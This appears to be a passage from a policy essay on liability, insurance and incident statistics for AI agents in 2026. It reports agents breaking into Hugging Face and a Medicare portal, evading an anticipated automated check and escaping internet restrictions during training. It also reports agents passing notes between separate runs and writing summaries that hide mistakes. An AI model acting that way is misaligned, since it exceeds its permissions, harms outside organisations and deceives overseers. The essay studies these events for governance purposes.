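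Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This rule suits an agent that overcharges customers while handling a company's sales. It fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, because OpenAI could argue that the agents had abandoned their assigned task, as an employer might if a delivery driver used the company van to rob a bank. A legislature applying vicarious liability to agents would have to decide whether to allow that defense. There is a strong case for refusing it, since agents that depart from their instructions are exactly the danger the rule is supposed to cover.

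Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, disagree with Ayres and Balkin about intentions. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Responsibility would still belong to people or companies. If courts accepted this approach, the way the agents planned and persisted at Hugging Face could count against OpenAI, even though no employee shared the plan.

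Legislators can also create crimes that require no intent. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, for food stored in a company warehouse that had rats. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent it. His fine was $250. Crimes of this kind tend to carry light penalties because courts are reluctant to jail people for things they didn't intend.

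### A $50 million firm and a $10 billion loss

Suppose a firm worth $50 million runs an agent that causes $10 billion of harm, and the firm has a 50 per cent chance of being held liable. If it could pay in full, it would expect to lose $5 billion. But it can't lose more than the $50 million it has, so it expects to lose only $25 million. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay in full *judgment-proof*.

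| Who can pay | Most that victims could collect | Expected payment at a 50 per cent chance of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm worth $50 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| The same firm with $1 billion of insurance | $1.05 billion | $525 million |
| Firm worth $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Tougher courts make little difference to the small firm. Doubling the damages changes nothing, because the firm already can't pay $10 billion. Making liability certain raises its expected loss only to $50 million, which is half a per cent of the harm. Criminal law traditionally filled this gap, since a person with no money can still go to prison, but that threat also disappears when no person is guilty.

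If the agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the disaster, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $250,000. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but a firm that counted only its own losses wouldn't buy it.

Compulsory insurance could change that. If the law required $1 billion of cover, the insurer would have to charge about $5 million a year to break even. It could waive most of that for firms with the safeguard, and spending $1 million on the safeguard would then make sense. If the law required cover for the full $10 billion, the premium would be at least $50 million a year, as much as the firm is worth. The firm would probably have to stop running the agent, which would be the right result unless the agent did more good than the harm it risked.

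Compulsory insurance works for cars partly because insurers have records of millions of crashes and can charge dangerous drivers more. Insurers have few serious incidents involving AI agents to learn from, and the models change before the records are long enough to be useful. Car crashes also mostly happen independently, whereas one fault in a popular AI model could lead thousands of firms to file claims at once and bankrupt the insurers.

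Nuclear power is a closer precedent than cars. American reactor operators have to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident at any plant, contribute to a shared fund. But Congress capped the industry's total liability, so the public bears the risk of a loss above the cap. The largest AI companies are worth many times $10 billion, so they could pay more in damages than a start-up that runs a similar model, but a large enough harm would exceed their assets too.

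### Agents that obey the law or have something to lose

Developers could instead try to design agents that refuse to break human laws, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The proposal is meant for future agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit many of the crimes that people commit with computers. Such a design would work before any harm occurred, so it wouldn't depend on whether anyone could pay for the harm afterwards.

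Training AI agents to obey the law could fail in two ways. Training has already produced behaviour that developers didn't intend, so it might not instil respect for the law. An agent that meant to obey the law might also break it because it misunderstood its situation. Obedience to the law wouldn't have prevented most of the Claude models' intrusions, because the models thought their targets were simulated. It should, however, have stopped Opus 4.7 from continuing its intrusion into a company it thought was probably real.

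The threat of a penalty can affect how an AI itself behaves. The agents at Hugging Face responded to a kind of threat, an automated check that they wrongly expected. Under Becker's formula, they would either follow the rules or try to reduce their chance of being caught, and they mostly did the latter. Punishing an AI would therefore require very reliable detection, or it might teach agents to hide what they did.

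Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving sufficiently advanced AI systems some legal rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts. They argue that an AI system whose aims conflict with people's has little reason to cooperate if people can switch it off at will. If it could trade with people and keep what it earned, it would have something to lose by attacking them. This would work only for systems with stable aims that property could advance, and there is little evidence of such aims so far. A system powerful enough to take what it wanted would also have no need to trade. Giving property to a system whose aims people didn't choose could also make that system harder to control.

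### Agents that nobody owns

Every agent in the 2026 break-ins belonged to a company with lawyers, employees and a bank account. Regulators could order OpenAI to produce documents and ask its executives to explain themselves. Nobody could do either with an agent that ran on stolen computing power after its owner had died, vanished or lost control of it.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on why legal personhood wouldn't solve this. She argues that courts have recognised non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but always through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents may have no such human. If the law declared such an agent a legal person, victims could sue it on paper but would have nobody to collect from.

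Someone must have started the agent, and the threat of liability might make that person more careful. The threat works best on people who expect to be found and have money to lose. It works less well on someone who downloaded an open-weight model, altered it and ran it anonymously. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress investigators shouldn't punish people who created something lawfully if a criminal later changed it and spread it. That seems right only if the developer couldn't have foreseen the change.

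In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund could help the victims of ownerless agents, but it wouldn't deter the agents, because they don't pay the levy. Only denying agents the resources they need works against them directly. For example, companies that rent out servers or open bank accounts can check who their customers are. All of these companies would have to check, because an agent can try one supplier after another, as Mythos 5 did with email providers.

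### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the break-ins by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the operators of AI agents.

Hawley also opened a Senate investigation in September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called its decision to continue testing "reckless" because, he wrote, it already knew that its agents were misbehaving. Such knowledge could matter a great deal in court, but the public evidence for it is incomplete. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that METR's assessment, which Hawley cited, didn't establish when OpenAI found out. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI*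 (2026) doubts that the inquiry will achieve much. House members had asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August, and it provided only some of them, a week late.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents about the incidents. The marketing matters because a company that promised strict safeguards and didn't have them may have deceived its customers, whatever its agents intended.

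California has gone furthest by suing OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community). It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

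EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, which would hardly deter it. The total would be far higher if the court instead counted each misled customer. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it tests its models. An order to change the tests could prevent more harm than a fine, provided the court could tell whether OpenAI was obeying it.

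Others want to stop AI development until someone can supervise it. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing frontier models without outside oversight. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking to suspend further AI development.

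## How much time society has before a capability spreads

The groups suing to suspend AI development want time for supervision to catch up. Societies usually had that time with earlier technologies, and often took decades to catch up.

Volvo began fitting the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. The American government required belts in new cars from 1968, but most people didn't wear them, and no state required them to until New York did in 1984. About one American driver in seven used a belt then. Use reached 90 per cent in 2016, 57 years after Volvo's first belts. Much of the delay was political, since the Australian state of Victoria had made wearing belts compulsory in 1970.

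Defending personal computers against worms took less time, though it's harder to say when the work was finished. Robert Morris's worm had shown the danger in 1988. Microsoft made security a priority in 2002, after worms such as Code Red had spread through hundreds of thousands of machines running Windows. In August 2004 it released an update that turned on a firewall by default, to block unrequested connections. That was three years after Code Red and sixteen after Morris's worm. Even so, Conficker infected millions of computers in 2008, using a flaw that Microsoft had repaired a month earlier.

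Both responses came late but still worked, because the danger had changed fairly little in the meantime. A seat belt designed in 1959 held a driver just as well in a crash in 1984. But by the time a slow response to AI is ready, models may have capabilities it wasn't designed to handle.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time available for a response an *adaptation buffer*. It starts when there is a clear sign that the best models have a dangerous capability, or soon will, and ends when that capability is widely available. In between, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

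The idea depends on distinguishing two kinds of target. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models can do at the time, while a *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid. Toner's shrinking-uranium scenario is about the fixed kind. Most misuse involves fixed capabilities, because an attack on a power grid does the same damage whether or not a better model exists.

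Toner thought one buffer, the time before a capability spreads, had already begun. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The laboratory trial in summer 2025 then found that AI gave novices little help, so OpenAI's warning seems to have been usefully early.

### Why a capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost with a simple model. A developer's money buys a certain number of computing operations, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance:

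performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is how much computing a dollar buys, and f_a is how well the algorithms use it. The computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Over four years, the first trend would cut the cost of reaching a given performance by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of about 40, or roughly 160 together. The actual fall was similar, with the cost of training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on that test dropping from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

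As the cost of a given level of AI performance falls, more people can afford it (the *access effect*), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the *performance effect*). The biggest spenders therefore tend to encounter a new danger first, and by the time a small company reaches the same level, they usually have a better model. Their lead shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. For example, programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more could barely improve them.

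Pilz and colleagues point out that people can also gain access to a capability without training a model. A developer can publish a model's weights, or a spy can steal them. One well-funded company can therefore end the delay before a capability spreads, long before an ordinary criminal could afford to train such a model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The delay between the best closed models and open-weight models of the same ability is the best available measure of how long society has before a capability spreads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this delay with an index that combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figure,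 based on a different general index.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability narrowed on its tests. The two Epoch AI averages moved slightly toward a longer lag.

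The lag on a given day also depends on who has just released a model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

An average lag may not apply to the capability people fear most. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. AISI warns that its own results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match that jump. The buffer for Mythos Preview's abilities could therefore be longer than the table suggests. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

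These models cost little to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it resembled. People who want to run a model on their own computer have to wait somewhat longer. Toner thought an ability that needed a world-class cluster could often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

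New techniques can also improve a model that everyone already has. In a Lyptus Research study described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could manage hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it process ten million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) instead of two million, this rose to 10.5 hours. If someone finds a cheap way to do the same with an open-weight model, society will have no time to prepare before the new ability spreads.

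### Nine doublings in three years

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Recent progress has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

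Suppose a government needs three years to respond to a new danger, as Microsoft did after Code Red. If the length of tasks that AI models can do kept doubling every four months, it would double nine times in those three years, a 512-fold increase. If models could do one-hour tasks when the government started, later models could do 512-hour tasks by the time it finished.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | A one-hour horizon becomes |
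|---|---|---|
| 4 months (recent models) | 9 | 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks |
| 5.7 months (hacking tasks since 2024, from Lyptus Research) | 6.3 | 80 hours, or two working weeks |
| 196 days (all models since 2019) | 5.6 | 48 hours, or just over a working week |

The answer changes tenfold depending on which trend is used, and there are good reasons to doubt that any of the trends will hold neatly. By February 2026 METR was calling its set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities METR cares about are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom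 America.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

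Work inside companies may be harder for AI models than METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tests favour clear-cut problems whose answers a computer can check. Using OpenAI's data, he finds that the length of real tasks its models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

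Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to the company's use of AI in its own research. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't properly check these findings.

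Even a perfect measure of task length wouldn't measure danger. Preparing a company's accounts may take a person weeks and threaten nobody, while a short phone call can trick an employee into giving away a password. Length matters more for attacks with many steps. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, but the network has no active defenders. Reliability matters too, because an attack that fails half the time is good enough for a criminal who can try again but much less useful to someone who will be caught after the first failure. A model with a horizon 512 times longer might be far more dangerous or hardly more dangerous, depending on what was stopping attackers before.

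### Who has to wait for adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI, but most defenders are organisations. A hospital has to approve the purchase of a new security tool, train its staff and make the tool work with old equipment, while a criminal can download a model in an evening. The obstacles that delay AI's effect on jobs also delay the hospital's defences. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a gang can.

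Software security shows how little time society may have to respond. In 2003, the Blaster worm appeared 26 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited, which gave careful users time to install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each time.

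Some defenders can move quickly too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and a browser company can send a fix to all its users without waiting for each of them to act. Some attackers also face delays. Terrorist groups are slow to trust new weapons, and biological weapons require a laboratory, materials and practice. Slow adoption is therefore a bad reason for confidence about hacking, but a somewhat better one about biological weapons.

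Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions could delay a capability's spread by a few months. That is too short for defences that take years, but it can be enough to repair a browser. A short delay is more useful if defenders already have work ready to do.

### Forecasts, delays and faster responses

Suppose again that a defence takes three years to build and the open-weight lag is six months. If work starts when the capability first appears, the capability will have been widespread for 30 months by the time the defence is ready. A forecast that persuades people to start a year earlier cuts this gap to 18 months. Persuading open-weight developers to delay release by three months cuts it to 15. If the government could also halve the time needed to build the defence, it would be ready three months before the capability spread.

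Apart from a faster response, forecasts would save the most time, but only if people trust them. Toner wants more trials that measure how much models help novices with dangerous tasks, so that warnings are specific. Pilz and colleagues note, however, that performance improves smoothly while particular capabilities can appear abruptly. A forecast based on the trend in hacking would have placed Mythos Preview's abilities about seven months too late, an error as long as the buffer itself. Defences that would be useful even if the forecast were wrong are therefore worth starting early. Toner's examples include disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment.

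*Staged access* means giving a model to selected users before everyone else. For example, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find flaws in important software. Staged access does little to slow the developers of open-weight models, but it lets defenders use the time before the capability spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. Government reviews before release could also give warning, although The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't yet cover open-weight models.

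Toner also supports limited attempts to slow the spread. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which publish many of the leading open-weight models. American developers have also made *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs, harder. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result, but Raschka's figure for December was still about three months.

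### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their AI work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

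Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes a more lasting arrangement: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. Less than two months after the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace.

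A pause by the leading companies doesn't necessarily lengthen the adaptation buffer. Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind and the leaders pause for two. Capabilities the leaders already have will spread on the same dates as before. New ones will appear two months late. If the open-weight developers work independently, they will still reach those new capabilities on the original dates, so the buffer shrinks from six months to four. If they depend on copying the leaders, the pause delays them too, and society gains two months before the next dangerous capability spreads.

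OpenAI's September pause was instead meant to stop its own agents from getting out of control. Toner explicitly exempts AI takeover from her argument for adaptation buffers, and the Hugging Face break-in illustrates one reason for that exemption. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, so the public was exposed to it before it had spread. An adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its wide availability, so it gives no protection against a model that does damage from the developer's own computers. Pausing the model does protect the public, as long as no other developer is running a similar one.

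Toner is not confident about misuse either. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

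## Whether incidents still teach when the risk changes quickly

Extra time is useful only if people can find out which precautions work. With cars, they found out mostly by counting crashes. American police record them, and since 1975 the federal government has kept a file on every fatal crash on public roads.

Road death counts can mislead because they rise when people drive more. About 13,000 Americans died in road crashes in 1921 and about 51,000 in 1966. But Americans drove about 17 times as far in 1966, so the death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles to 5.5. By 2023 it was about 1.26. Most of the fall came before the first federal safety standards for new cars took effect in the late 1960s, so we can't tell from the overall rate how much those standards helped.

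William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the federal road-safety agency in 1966, gave researchers a more systematic way to look for causes. He divided a crash into three phases. Before the crash, the driver may be drunk or the brakes worn. During it, belts and padding affect how much force reaches the body. Afterwards, survival may depend on how soon an ambulance comes. He considered the people, the vehicle and the surroundings in each phase, which gave researchers nine places to look for a remedy. Most earlier safety campaigns had concentrated on one of these, the driver's behaviour before the crash.

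Researchers also tested remedies one at a time. In the 1970s they fitted taxis and company cars with a third brake light, high up at the back, and found that it roughly halved the collisions it was meant to prevent. The government required the light on new cars from the 1986 model year. A decade of crash records showed that in the long run it reduced rear-end collisions by only about 4 per cent, probably because drivers had got used to it. The light was still worth its small cost, but researchers needed years of data to measure its lasting effect.

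This method needs plenty of incidents, reliable reports and a known amount of exposure, such as miles driven. The hazard also has to stay roughly the same while people count incidents, as rear-end collisions did between 1985 and 1995.

### How long it takes to see a rate halve

Suppose a government introduces a rule for AI agents and wants to know whether the rule has halved the rate of incidents. By the usual standards, it accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real halving. It then needs a record of about 46 incidents before the rule and about 23 in an equal period after it.

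These numbers follow from a convenient property of random counts. The square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one half, however large the count is. The difference between two such roots therefore has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or 0.71. To meet both standards, the expected difference has to be 2.8 times as large as that (1.96 for the 5 per cent level plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent power):

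√46 − √23 ≈ 1.99 ≈ 2.8 × 0.71

If there are five incidents a month before the rule and 2.5 a month after it, each period lasts just over nine months, so the study takes about 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it increases 24-fold during the study.

| True effect of the rule | Incidents needed before and after | Length of the study | Doublings in that time |
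|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts incidents by a quarter | 219 and 164 | 7 years 3 months | 22 |
| Cuts them by half | 46 and 23 | 18 months | 4.6 |
| Cuts them by three quarters | 16 and 4 | 6 months | 1.6 |

By the end of the 18 months, people are using different agents from those they used at the start, and probably many more of them. If the number of incidents hasn't fallen, the rule may be useless, or it may have halved a risk that would otherwise have doubled. If the number has fallen, that may be because the newer models behave better, not because of the rule. The government could still recognise a rule that worked extremely well, but it would miss most modest improvements, which have contributed a lot to road safety.

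The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Counting each agent as a separate incident would give a large sample within three days, but most of them would not be independent because the agents were copying one another.

For incidents that have never happened, statisticians use the *rule of three*. If *n* independent trials produce no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. A thousand runs without a break-in are therefore compatible with one break-in every 333 runs, and ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with an underlying rate of three per decade. Anthropic found a rate of one in 23,500 in its tests. To be confident that a new model does better, the company would need about 70,000 clean runs, and it would have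 to start again with the next model.

Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that OpenAI's models passed notes through an internal system between training runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI thinks such contact may undermine the assumption that its training and test examples are independent.

### What AI incident databases count

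The two best-known public collections define an incident differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no agreed definition in July 2025.

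Both collections depend heavily on news reports, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that journalists favour events that are novel, emotive or clearly harmful. The collections therefore tend to miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

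Large English-speaking companies also get more attention. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI had more incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent company. We can't tell from the count alone whether OpenAI's products are more dangerous, more popular, or more closely watched by reporters.

Knowing how much a technology is used would help. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of miles driven for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. They estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This measure is very rough, since people can use a program daily without bookmarking it, or bookmark it and never run it.

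Self-driving cars are the exception, because California requires companies to report test collisions and the distance their cars drive themselves, so researchers can calculate a rate. Even for these cars, the AI Incident Database had only 75 incidents from more than ten years, and incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone couldn't establish the risk from such data. They recommend that expert panels judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading fast or under control, as public health officials do in an epidemic when case counts are poor.

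Detailed records can still mislead someone who treats them as a survey. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of incidents and security flaws involving AI agents. Among generative systems that had acted themselves, 54 per cent of the records for fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8 per cent for assistants. This difference does not show that autonomy makes agents nearly seven times as dangerous, because the records are not a representative sample.

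But the records reached the registry in different ways. Real attacks and spontaneous failures usually came to light because someone suffered harm, as happened in 179 of 202 records. Security researchers who find a flaw normally report it before anyone gets hurt, so only five of their 285 records involved harm. The mix of the two kinds varied greatly with the level of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, though it remains a good source of examples.

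### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how long an incident can go unrecorded. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

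Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, didn't notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency keeps for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why government systems missed the breach.

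The order of events is more worrying than the damage, which the deputy prime minister called relatively minor. The OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal about three weeks before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed immediately, it might have tightened its controls before the second incident. But it found the first through a review it began after the second, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

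Sometimes outsiders find the evidence first. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. The company then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Australia has promised stricter rules, but it is unclear what they will require. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November that the government would require companies to report such incidents immediately. But UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reported that the government had accepted a recommendation only to consider such a requirement.

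### The evidence dilemma

AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Car regulators also sometimes acted too early. The first American airbag rules led manufacturers to make bags strong enough to restrain an adult man without a seat belt, and in the 1990s some of these bags killed children and small adults in minor crashes. Investigators saw the pattern in the crash records, and in 1997 the government allowed weaker bags. Regulators could find and correct the mistake because crashes changed little from one year to the next.

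A government that makes a similar mistake with AI may not find out until the technology has changed. Waiting is also more dangerous. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis described the recent hacking incidents in October 2026 as early warnings and said major ones could come as soon as 2027. An 18-month study that began that month would not end until April 2028.

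Legislators can limit the downside of acting early by giving a rule an end date, so that a useless rule lapses. They will still need some evidence when that date arrives, and for AI they will have to get much of it from sources other than counts of past harm.

### Near misses

A lot of the evidence on aviation safety comes from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, who get some protection from penalties in return. If near misses with AI agents were ten times as common as harmful incidents, the 18-month study would take less than two months.

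Counts of near misses can track the risk of serious accidents only if the two have the same causes. An incident in which an AI agent uploads a file without permission may reveal little about the risk of one attacking a power station. Reporting habits also have to stay constant. After a new reporting rule, a sudden rise in reports may just mean that staff have started to comply. NASA warns that the voluntary reports it collects can't show how often something happens.

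OpenAI now publishes some near misses. It released six reports of unexpected behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) notes that an incident needn't have harmed anyone to qualify. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, but Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company set no deadline for complex cases. Cases that affect outsiders, such as the Medicare breach, are likely to be complex.

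OpenAI cautions that the six reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave, but one of them includes a rate for one kind of misbehaviour. Models working on long tasks write summaries so that they can continue later, and some of these summaries included instructions to hide mistakes. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

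A random sample of about 600 summaries from each model would usually be enough to detect this eightfold fall. A developer can therefore collect in a day the kind of evidence that took road-safety researchers years. But the figures don't show whether Astra hid its mistakes less often or in ways that OpenAI's monitoring missed. Outsiders would need access to the summaries to find out.

### Learning from one accident

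Investigators can sometimes learn what they need from only a few incidents. In early 1954, two Comets, the first model of passenger jet, broke up over the Mediterranean. British engineers put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal split. They had found metal fatigue, a result that aircraft designers everywhere could use.

AI investigators have an advantage over those engineers, who can't rerun a car crash with the same driver. Investigators can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, much as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

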